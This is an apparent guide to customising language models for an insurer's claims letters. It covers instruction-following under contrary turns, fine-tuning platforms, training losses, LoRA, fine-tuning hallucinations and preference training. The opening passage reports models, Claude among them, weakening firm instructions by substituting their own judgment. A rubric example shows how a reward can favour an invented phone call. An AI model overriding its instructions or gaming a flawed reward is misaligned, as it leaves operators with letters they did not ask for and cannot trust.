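| Finance and wealth management | 65.4% | 6.5% |
| All areas | 36.2% | 5.8% |

The exact rates depend on what counts as weakening an instruction, so the differences between models are more informative than any single figure. The insurer's risk is that an adjuster asks for a firm refusal of the slow-leak claim and gets a letter hinting that the company might reconsider. When AlShikh challenged 65 of Claude's changes, about three quarters of the replies included an admission that Claude had substituted its own judgment. But an adjuster can't challenge a change without noticing it. The insurer should compare several models on its own letters before deciding it needs to train one.

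### When earlier turns contradict the rule

A written rule can also conflict with the rest of the conversation, because language models continue patterns, including those in their own earlier replies. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) measured this conflict in 13 models. In one version of the test, the user's first message was an instruction to translate every question into Russian. The researchers then inserted 1 to 50 turns in which the assistant appeared to have translated into French, asked a new question and checked which language the model used. Other versions used personas, programming languages and fixed phrases.

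The table shows results for some of the models on tasks that needed a full reply, without written-out reasoning. The last column gives the fewest contrary turns at which the model followed the instruction half the time or less.

| Model | Followed the instruction, on average | Contrary turns needed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62% | 16 |
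| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 43 |
| Qwen3 235B | 32% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 4% | 1 |

Most models did worse when told to give the same short phrase every time. The average across all 13 was 27% for fixed phrases and 43% for full replies. A follow-up on three models suggests that giving varied replies protects them. When the models had to sort questions into "science" or "humanities", they failed much as they did with fixed phrases, even though they had to read each question. They did better when writing a few sentences on a set topic. An assistant that labels a long series of claims "covered" or "excluded" in one conversation is therefore probably at more risk than one that writes letters.

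Whether some models followed an instruction depended heavily on its content. Claude Opus 4.6 followed fixed-phrase instructions 87% of the time when they fitted its values and the facts ("I love being helpful"), but only 6% of the time when they didn't ("I hate being helpful"). Similarly, a rule that makes the assistant disappoint a sympathetic customer may be among the first it fails to follow.

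Reasoning in writing before replying helped both models tested this way. GPT-5.2 rose from 57% to 92% on full replies, and Hermes-4 from 4% to 60%. Some failures remained. In one case, Hermes-4 wrote in its reasoning that it had been told to use Russian but that the user must have meant French, and it continued in French. In another, it wrote that it would follow the instruction and then gave the wrong answer.

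Resistance to contrary turns seems to come largely from post-training. Camassa and Shiller compared three stages of OLMo 3.1, an open model whose developers publish the intermediate versions. After instruction tuning alone, the model followed the instruction in 4% of the full-reply tests. Training on preference comparisons raised this to 22%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatic checks did not raise it further. An organisation that tunes a model on example replies should therefore test long conversations again afterwards. Asking the model whether it will obey cannot replace this testing. In the fixed-phrase tests, Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction 14% of the time but followed it 93% of the time.

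The experiment was artificial, since real conversations rarely contain twenty planted violations. The instruction was also in the user's message, which ranks below the system prompt, and newer versions of several of these models are already in use. Still, an assistant that breaks a rule once leaves an example of breaking it in its own context. The insurer can limit the effect of such examples by starting a new conversation for each claim and having a program remove any reply that visibly breaks a rule before the next turn. Repeating the important rules near the latest message may also help, since the original instruction gets further away with every turn.

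### OpenAI closes fine-tuning while others sell it

In May 2026 OpenAI began to close the self-serve platform on which customers trained its models, following the schedule in its *Deprecations*. On 7 May, it stopped organisations that had never tuned a model from starting. On 2 July, it cut off those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

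*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI gave customers its reasons. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so fewer customers need training. This is a change from its earlier advice. When OpenAI opened GPT-4o to tuning, it recommended tuning for controlling the structure and tone of replies and for following complex instructions in a specialist field, and as late as 2025 it was comparing a tuned model to a tailored suit.

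The fall in demand is weaker evidence than it looks, because customers could tune only older models. A developer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, pointed out that instruction tuning was available only for the GPT-4.1 family and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini. Many customers sensibly chose an untuned new model over a tuned old one, but that doesn't tell us how much they would have gained from tuning the new one. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to prefer prompts, since it sells the use of its general models. Another poster suspected that it wanted the computing power for other things, though nobody in the thread had evidence of this.

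Thinking Machines Lab has the opposite interest, because it sells Tinker, a service that runs customers' own training code on the company's hardware, using open-weight models with between 4 billion and a trillion parameters. In *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the company argues that few organisations trained models because no good platform existed, and says that business customers have since trained models that beat the leading general ones at the customers' own tasks. The one result it charts is for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose tool-use accuracy rose from 42.9% to 63.2% with instruction tuning and to 70.6% with a newer method called self-distillation. This shows that training can improve a small model, but the chart doesn't compare it with a large, well-prompted one.

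Other companies still offer tuning. Sawers lists Google for Gemini and Amazon for Claude, and Microsoft announced that it would keep offering tuning for GPT-4o after OpenAI stopped. All three earn money from tuning. Sawers writes for Tessl, whose products manage the software around a model, so his employer gains if customers stop training.

Sawers reports a more detailed account from Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools. Voss said that a few firms with their own machine learning teams, such as the makers of the coding tool Cursor, train more than ever, while everyone else has moved the work into the "harness", meaning the prompts, tools and tests around the model. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) argues that the large labs now train models to suit a handful of uses and their own harnesses, which makes the models less adaptable elsewhere. If that continues,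 organisations with unusual tasks may find prompting harder. For now, the evidence for this argument is mainly anecdotes from programmers.

### Sorting the insurer's failures

None of these companies knows how well a general assistant will handle the insurer's claims, but the insurer can find out. Suppose it takes 200 closed claims on which its senior adjusters agree and runs a general assistant on them, with the rules in the system prompt and the documents supplied by retrieval. The assistant gets 46 wrong (these figures are again invented). It would then help to find out why it failed on each of these claims by changing one thing at a time.

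| What the insurer tries | If that solves the problem | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the rule so that a new employee would understand it | The prompt was at fault | 18 |
| Paste in the right clause and report by hand | Retrieval was at fault | 15 |
| Block the payment in the insurer's own software | The rule never needed a model | 5 |
| None of these works | Training may help | 8 |

The first row is large because organisations tend to leave out what their staff already know. Prompts that say too much can cause the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises describing what a good result looks like, which limits apply and what evidence is available, and warns against copying every instruction from an old prompt. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 reads prompts literally, so an old rule that staff no longer follow could cause new errors.

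Retrieval suits information that changes, such as policy wordings and repair prices, or that is too long to fit in a prompt. It works less well when the model has to use an unfamiliar system rather than look something up. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of C3 AI, a business software company whose private way of defining data doesn't appear in public training text. With retrieval alone, models passed 11% of C3 AI's coding tests. Adding agents and tools brought leading models to about 60%, but each response took around two minutes. C3 AI published these figures to explain why it trains its own models, so it isn't a neutral source. An insurer with a decades-old claims format could have the same problem, and two minutes is a long time for a customer to wait in a chat window.

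The eight remaining claims might depend on a private format like this, or on judgments that adjusters make but can't put into words. Before collecting training data, the insurer should try a stronger model and a few worked examples in the prompt. If neither is enough, the checklist in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* is still useful, though the service is closing. Experts who work independently from the same information should reach the same answer. The model should already succeed some of the time, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen good replies that it produces. And a lucky guess shouldn't earn a high score. "Covered or excluded" fails the last test, since a model that guesses at random is right half the time. Asking for the clause, the sum and the reason as well would make guessing much harder.

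Cost can justify training even when the prompt works, but only at high volume. If the rules and worked examples add 6,000 tokens to each claim, at £2 per million tokens, they cost 1.2p a claim. If adjusters who cost £40 an hour write 500 training examples at 20 minutes each, the examples alone cost about £6,700. Even if training made the extra text unnecessary, the insurer would need about 560,000 claims to recover that, which would take more than five years at 100,000 claims a year.

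A tuned model on somebody else's platform may not last that long. GPT-4.1 nano is dated April 2025, and OpenAI scheduled its tuned versions for removal in October 2026, about 18 months later. An open-weight model avoids this problem because the insurer can keep a copy. The financial case for tuning is also much stronger if a small tuned model can replace a large general one, since the saving then applies to every token. More ambitious training costs far more. According to Lorica, Thomson Reuters puts the cost of its two-year effort at roughly $40 million.

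If the insurer trains a model, it should compare the tuned model with the newest general assistant running on the improved prompt. It should use new claims for the comparison, because it will already have adjusted the prompt to fit the original 200.

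## Instruction tuning on the organisation's own examples

Suppose some failures remain that no prompt can fix, so the insurer decides to train an open-weight general assistant. Instruction tuning is the obvious place to start, because the insurer's archive already holds 2,000 claim letters and the files they were based on.

### From claim files to training pairs

Each letter becomes the reply in a training example, and the request is everything the adjuster had when writing it, such as the customer's account, the plumber's report and the policy clauses. Senior adjusters should read the letters first, drop those whose decisions were overturned after a complaint and correct any wrong sums. Someone also has to remove private data, because a model can repeat passages it trained on. Invented names and addresses work better than blanks, which the model would learn to put in its own letters.

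A program then arranges each pair in the model's chat template, the layout of special markers that shows where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The insurer should keep the template the model's developer used, so the new pairs look like the conversations the assistant already handles.

The program also masks the request, so training ignores how well the model predicts those tokens. The model still reads the request before predicting the reply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason: the model should learn to answer customers, and training it to predict their questions can make it memorise them. Masking doesn't always help. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), the same model trained on the same 30,000 examples scored an average of 38.7 with masking and 39.4 without. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*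 (2025) argues for weighting the request and the reply differently, rather than always ignoring the request. Still, masking is the default, and a difference of 0.7 points in African-language mathematics doesn't give an insurer a reason to change it.

### The loss, one token at a time

Training lowers a number called the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token the adjuster actually wrote. Say the letter reads "your policy excludes gradual leaks". If the model gave "gradual" a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. For a reply of n tokens, the usual loss is the average:

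loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token | request, earlier tokens of the reply)

The training program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect this number, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The push towards the right token is proportional to 1 − p, so it is four times stronger when p is 0.2 than when p is 0.8. Training therefore changes the model most where its predictions differ most from the letters.

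The training loss gives every token of a reply equal weight. In a 300-token letter, the sum payable might take up three tokens and so carry 1% of the weight, possibly no more than "Yours sincerely". A model can therefore lower its loss substantially by learning the insurer's stock phrases while still stating the wrong sum.

The insurer also has to choose a learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and the number of passes through the data. In *RAFT*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on about 2,000 question-and-answer pairs per field, which is close to the insurer's case. They used a learning rate of 0.000005 and three passes, with 16 pairs in each step, so the run took only about 375 steps. A much higher rate or many more passes would make the model more likely to memorise individual letters.

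A held-out set of examples, which the model never trains on, helps determine when to stop training, but the loss on that set is a poor guide by itself. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that how well a version of *LIMA*, their 65-billion-parameter model, predicted held-out text didn't track the quality of its replies. They ran fifteen passes over the training data and used 50 held-out requests to choose a version from between the fifth and the tenth. The insurer's adjusters could choose a version the same way, provided that all letters from one claim, or from one standard template, go on the same side of the split. Otherwise the held-out set will contain near-copies of the training letters, and the model will appear better than it is.

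### Training under 1% of the weights

A large part of a language model's weights sit in square or nearly square tables of numbers called matrices. One with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA leaves this matrix, W, as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

W + B × A

Here B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is the same size as W, but together they hold only 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, 0.8% of the number in W. The 16 is the adapter's rank, which limits how complicated the change to W can be. *MemSFT* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used rank 8 for its LoRA comparison, with an adapter on every matrix in the model's attention and feed-forward layers.

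Training this way needs much less memory and produces a small file, which the insurer can remove to restore the original model or swap for another when a motor claim arrives. But training only a few weights can still change the model's behaviour a lot, and Wang and colleagues' LoRA models showed severe forgetting.

### Does it teach anything beyond style?

LIMA also makes the best-known argument that instruction tuning mostly selects a style. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 carefully chosen examples and no human feedback training. Across 300 requests, people judged LIMA's replies at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and they tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 machine-written examples. Adding 30 written dialogues greatly improved its handling of longer conversations, which suggests that the model already had some of that ability.

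Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", the stage that produces a base model, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) supported it more directly by examining where tuning changes the probabilities of individual tokens.

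In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) objected that these experiments mostly measured chat, where style matters a lot. They trained Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples for tasks with checkable answers. Formatting errors largely disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as they added more.

They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared the two models' replies, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. An insurer that asked a general model to pick the better of two claim letters could likewise choose the model that is less accurate at the insurer's own task.

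Part of the disagreement is about what the hypothesis means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposed measuring it by the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score with access to a model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or an adapter, all compressed. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the base model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on school mathematics. Without help, none of the base models tested had scored above 29.6%. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones barely improved on that.

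On this account, both sides are right about different scores. A little information is enough for a model to reach most of its final score, but the last few points may take much more. For the insurer, a hundred good letters would probably be enough to teach the house style, while reading a plumber's report correctly is more like the mathematics. This is a guess for any particular model, because these experiments mostly started from base models, and a general assistant has already been trained extensively in both style and reasoning.

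### Teaching new facts raises the rate of false ones

An organisation might hope to teach a model its product details by training on them. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using simple factual questions and a Google base model, PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each question many times, with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. If it never gave the right answer, they counted the fact as unknown. They sorted the other facts by how reliably the model produced them, then trained separate copies of the model on each kind of fact and tested them on new questions.

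The table gives the share of correct answers when training stopped where performance on a held-out set was best, and after 50 passes through the training examples, when the models had fully learned them.

| Facts in the training examples | All test questions, stopped early | All, 50 passes | Questions the base model reliably got right, stopped early | Reliable, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
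| Sometimes known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Rarely known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The last row is the alarming one. After learning thousands of new facts, the model got almost half of the questions wrong that it used to answer reliably. It learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping early avoided most of the damage, mainly because the model hadn't yet learned the new facts. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results of mixed training sets:

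accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned)

If half the examples are of each kind, a model that has learned only the known half would score about 40.6%. Learning the other half as well would lower its score to 36.4%.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open-weight models and looked for the cause. As a small Qwen model learned new facts, its accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. Accuracy didn't fall when they left the new facts out.

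The damage depended on what the new facts were about. Teaching the model about invented places with city-like names, such as "Bergadena", caused mistakes about real cities. Teaching it random strings of characters did almost no harm, even with a million of them. Kaplan and colleagues take this as evidence that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things, rather than simply exceeding the model's capacity. If they are right, an insurer's product names and clause wordings would be among the worst things to teach this way, because they closely resemble those of other insurers.

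Kaplan and colleagues found two remedies. One was to train only the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another. The model then learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and its accuracy on old facts stayed at 93%. The other was to penalise the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an early snapshot of itself. It then learned nearly all the new facts and lost only about 2 points of accuracy on the old ones. LoRA did little better than ordinary training at any rank they tried. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports an easier remedy, in which adding a few known facts late in training reduced false answers.

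The problem also appears in ordinary instruction data, which rarely consists of bare facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the replies in 3,468 conversations into separate claims and tested the base model on each. It answered correctly on about 79% of the claims that needed outside knowledge. They then trained copies of the model on versions of the data with different shares of claims the base model had answered correctly, and used each copy to generate biographies of 500 people.

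| Known share of claims in training | Claims that checked out | Correct claims in total | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |

Cleaning the data halfway hardly changed the error rate. Cleaning it fully made the model more accurate when it answered, but the model refused over 40% of the requests and gave fewer correct facts overall. That may be a good trade for claims handling, where the assistant can pass a case to an adjuster. The insurer can also avoid most of the problem by including the policy clause and the report in every request, so that the model can take the letter's facts from the request. Becker and colleagues counted only factual claims that the request didn't already supply.

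### Rephrased, changed and newer requests

A tuned model will receive requests that differ from its examples. Differences in wording alone seem to be a minor problem. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, used one fixed instruction to train models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, then tested them with paraphrases of that instruction. Training cut the variation in results between paraphrases by 54–71% in Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model showed no reliable change, perhaps because its results varied little before training.

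A change in what the instruction means is much more dangerous. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The prompt always named the moves as up, down, left and right. They then told the model to use numbers instead, or made the puzzle harder. These are the success rates for a Qwen model:

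| Training examples | Same puzzle | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed move names, answers only | 98% | 0% | 64% | 19% |
| Varied move names, answers only | 91% | 89% | 53% | 9% |
| Fixed move names, with written reasoning | 100% | 80% | 53% | 28% |
| Varied move names, with written reasoning | 100% | 98% | 74% | 40% |

The model in the top row still solved the puzzles after the renaming, but it went on writing "up" and "down". The renamed part of the prompt had never changed during training, so the model had learned to ignore it. The insurer's £5,000 rule could fail in the same way. If every training request contains the sentence "pass claims above £5,000 to an adjuster", the model may learn the number and ignore the sentence. It would then keep applying the £5,000 limit after the insurer raised it to £7,500. A simple precaution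 is to vary the limit across the training examples and change the correct replies to match.

LIMA gives some evidence on how a model handles rare requests. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 replies to requests unlike anything in the training data and judged 45% excellent and 20% failures, compared with 50% and 12% in a general sample of 50. The samples are small, so they show only that performance didn't collapse on unfamiliar requests.

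The age of the examples and the users they come from also affect how well a tuned model performs. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tuned 81 models on real requests to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They compared each one with a model trained on the same kind of requests as those in the test. Models trained on older requests lost 44% of these comparisons and won 37%. Models trained on requests from a different group of users, defined by when people had started using the service and how often they used it, lost about 88% and won 2%.

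The second result is hard to take at face value. By Seegmiller and Preum's main measure, requests from different user groups were more alike than requests from different months. The test for time was also less demanding, because the comparison model had trained on both older and newer requests. But an insurer whose archive comes mostly from customers who write letters should still test the assistant on customers who send short chat messages.

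Variety in the examples is the main protection, and it seems to matter more than quantity once the model has the basics. In a test with a smaller model, Zhou and colleagues found that 2,000 varied questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, worked better than 2,000 how-to articles of similar quality. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) describes a method for picking the most useful examples from a large pool. Results were best with about 15% of the pool and declined slightly as more was added. This is consistent with the findings of Raghavendra and colleagues, because their extra examples were all relevant to a task with right answers. A tenth letter about a slow leak may therefore add much more than a thousandth letter about a storm-damaged fence.

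### What 2,000 claim letters would teach

The model would learn from the letters to open with the decision, cite the clause, state the sum and explain how to appeal, all in the insurer's tone. It would also learn patterns that nobody meant to include.

| In the archive | What the model would learn | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "As we discussed on the phone" | To mention calls that never took place | Add the call notes to the request, or cut the phrase |
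| Clause numbers from a withdrawn policy | To cite clauses that no longer apply | Correct the letter and put the current clause in the request |
| Extra payments to customers who complained twice | To pay more to persistent customers | Make it a written rule or remove those letters |
| Settlements above £5,000, written by adjusters | To settle claims that it should pass on | Replace the letter with a referral |

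The last row is easy to miss because those letters are perfectly correct. An adjuster was allowed to send them and the assistant isn't.

The model also learns the adjusters' plain mistakes. Suppose they wrongly paid one in ten borderline leak claims, with nothing in the files to show which. If the model gives "covered" a probability of 10% on such claims, its average loss on that word is 0.33. If it improves on the adjusters and gives "covered" only 1%, its loss rises to 0.47. The loss is lowest when the model copies the adjusters' error rate. Always choosing the most probable word would keep scattered mistakes like these out of the model's answers, but not mistakes that most adjusters make.

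The insurer would do better to select from the archive than to use all of it. If only 20 of the 2,000 letters deal with slow leaks, it could keep those, drop some of the letters about storm claims and have adjusters write 80 more about slow leaks. The new letters would cost about £1,070 at the price per example assumed earlier.

It could also have the model rewrite the adjusters' letters in its own words before training on them. Li and colleagues did this as one part of their method, accepting a rewrite only when its meaning stayed close to the original. The whole method raised accuracy in the new field by 23.2% over ordinary instruction tuning. This fits other evidence that training on a model's own correct answers preserves its accuracy. Any such change of format requires a new safety test, because *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) reports that reformatting the answers in harmless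 data could by itself make a model's safety behaviour better or worse.

Even a well-chosen set of letters contains no wrong letters for the model to learn to avoid, such as one that treats the stained ceiling as a burst pipe.

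## Training on preferences: reward model and reinforcement learning

Training on comparisons can include a wrong letter alongside the right one. Suppose the insurer's instruction-tuned model writes two letters about the stained ceiling. Letter A declines the claim because the policy excludes slow leaks, and letter B approves it as damage from a burst pipe. An adjuster who has the plumber's report picks A. A few thousand such choices are used to train a reward model that scores letters, and reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring ones.

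### From choices to scores

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts tokens, with one that outputs a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects those numbers to people's choices:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If letter A scores 1.5 and letter B scores 0.5, the gap is 1.0, and the formula gives a 73% probability that an adjuster will choose A. As in instruction tuning, the loss is a negative logarithm, −ln P, where P is now the predicted probability of the letter the adjuster chose. The loss is 0.31 if the adjuster chose A and 1.31 if the adjuster chose B.

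The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, and the better of two bad letters can still score well. The formula also assumes that preferences are never circular. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that real preferences sometimes are, when different qualities decide different comparisons. An adjuster might prefer letter A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its tone, and C to A because it is shorter.

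### The objective and its ideal solution

The language model then trains towards a high score, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as:

objective = average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The number β sets how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. In practice, the training program subtracts β times a reply's log-ratio from its reward. The log-ratio is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the reply has become. If β is 0.1, a letter with a reward of 2.0 and a log-ratio of 5 (about 148 times more probable than before) has a net reward of 2.0 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. A letter with a reward of 1.8 and a log-ratio of 1 has a higher net reward of 1.7.

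The objective has an exact ideal solution, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use to work out how much reward any method could gain:

ideal probability = starting probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model correctly declines 20% of slow-leak claims and pays the other 80%, and declining scores 1.0 more than paying. The ideal model then declines 40% of them when β is 1, 65% when β is 0.5, and practically all of them when β is 0.1.

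Reinforcement learning multiplies the probability of each reply, so a reply with zero probability stays at zero. Training can therefore only strengthen replies the model already writes, which is one reason to do instruction tuning first. A small β also magnifies the reward model's errors along with its correct judgments, so optimising too hard for a flawed score makes the letters worse.

### PPO, DPO and GRPO

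Training methods differ in how they approach this ideal and in what they need to do so.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, adds a critic alongside the policy and the reward model. The critic is a network that predicts how much reward each reply written during training will earn. If it predicted 1.2 and the letter earned 1.5 after the penalty, PPO uses the difference of 0.3 to make the letter's tokens more likely. PPO removes the incentive for further change once an update has changed a token's probability by a set proportion, often 20%, so one letter that scored well by chance can't change the model too much. Raheja and Pochhi call PPO "notoriously unstable", and it needs careful tuning and several networks in memory at once.

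Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model. Rearranging the ideal solution gives the reward as β times the reply's log-ratio, plus a constant that is the same for every reply to that request. The constant cancels when two replies are compared, so DPO can put the log-ratios straight into the Bradley–Terry formula:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−β(log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected))]

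Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises letter A's log-ratio to 2 and lowers letter B's to −3. With β at 0.1, the formula now gives A a 62% chance of being chosen, and the loss falls to 0.47. The program only has to compute probabilities for letters the insurer already has.

Ordinary DPO is simple, but it can't correct a new kind of error that the model develops during training, because no pair in the data contains it. The loss can also fall while the chosen letter becomes less probable, as long as the rejected letter's probability falls further. Online DPO reduces the first problem by repeatedly collecting new pairs from the current model, but a person or an automated judge must then compare them.

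Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the critic with a comparison among several replies that the model writes to the same request. A grader scores the replies, and each reply's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four replies scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0 have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so their advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Training makes the last reply more likely and the others less likely.

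If all the letters score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* that, with pass-or-fail grading, a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all eight attempts at a request 43% of the time. They trained a small model at Vanguard, the investment company, to rewrite search queries. Only 6.5% of its groups of attempts had any difference in score under pass-or-fail grading, compared with 44% under a graded reward. The graded reward improved search results by up to 6%, but the test used public general-knowledge questions rather than financial ones.

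| Method | What the insurer must supply | Networks besides the model itself | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Requests and a reward model | Starting copy, reward model, critic | Expensive and hard to keep stable |
| DPO | Pairs of letters with a choice | Starting copy | Learns only from the letters in the data |
| GRPO | Requests and any grader | Starting copy, and the grader if it is a model | Learns nothing from groups with equal scores |

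If the insurer has little data, DPO is probably the best way to use its adjusters' comparisons. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used DPO on an instruction-tuned open model with 8 billion parameters and raised its average score on nine tests from 54.1 to 60.3. PPO scored about the same with most decent reward models, and only its best run beat DPO. GRPO makes more sense if the insurer has few comparisons but a good automatic grader. Its closed claims could provide one, because each has a known clause and sum.

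The insurer can also use a grader without training the letter-writing model. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes several letters and the program sends the one the grader scores highest. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this method on safety and summarisation and found that it came close to the highest reward theoretically possible for a given KL divergence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. Best-of-N takes several times as much computation for every letter, but it lets the insurer easily test a grader before training anything on it.

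### When a program or a rubric gives the score

For the claims assistant, a program can compare the clause and the sum in a letter with the closed file and give a reward of 1 or 0. A rubric can cover the rest, such as whether the explanation makes sense. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites an experiment in which combining program-checked and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone.

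Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, divide the weights of the criteria that a reply meets by the total weight. An automatic check is the special case with one criterion. Using their weights, a rubric for the stained ceiling might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Cites the exclusion for slow leaks | 1.0 |
| Explains how to appeal | 0.7 |
| Suggests how to find a plumber | 0.3 |
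| Mentions nothing that isn't in the file | 0.9 |

A letter that contains an invented phone call but meets every other criterion scores 2.0 out of 2.9, or 0.69. A letter with no inventions that omits the exclusion scores 0.66. If these were the two best letters in a GRPO group, training would favour the one with the invented phone call. Multiplying the score by a factor for faithfulness, as Bansal and colleagues did in part of their reward, makes it much harder to offset an invention with high scores on other criteria.

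Gunjal and colleagues compared several kinds of reward by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 health questions. They tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers with rubrics written by physicians.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives one overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
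| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

The test probably favours models trained on rubrics, because it uses rubrics too. Still, the model-written rubrics matched the human ones only when the model writing them had a reference answer to work from. In a related experiment, a fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question.

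This means experts no longer have to judge every pair. At Vanguard, they graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. Bansal and colleagues turned the explanations into four weighted criteria and checked the resulting scores against the experts' grades before training. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had clinicians correct a language model's draft rubrics for 7,034 examples. Human feedback then consists mainly of reference answers, corrections to the criteria, and tests of whether the grader agrees with the experts. For the insurer, having experts grade a hundred letters and explain their grades would be an affordable start.

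### How often experts agree

Experts agree much more on some questions than on others. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians' scores matched 95% of the time on a set of treatment decisions but 67% of the time on a 19-point rubric for diagnostic reasoning. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians judging whether a model had given in to a patient reached an agreement of 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

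People often disagree on choices that involve values. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave 25 physicians 50 such cases, and any two of them chose the same action in 38–82% of cases. Two clinicians who compared model replies for *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) disagreed on 48 of 114 pairs, including 28 on which they made opposite choices. Their comments suggest that they understood the replies the same way but cared about different things. The insurer's adjusters would therefore probably agree on whether the policy covers a leak but disagree about which refusal is kinder.

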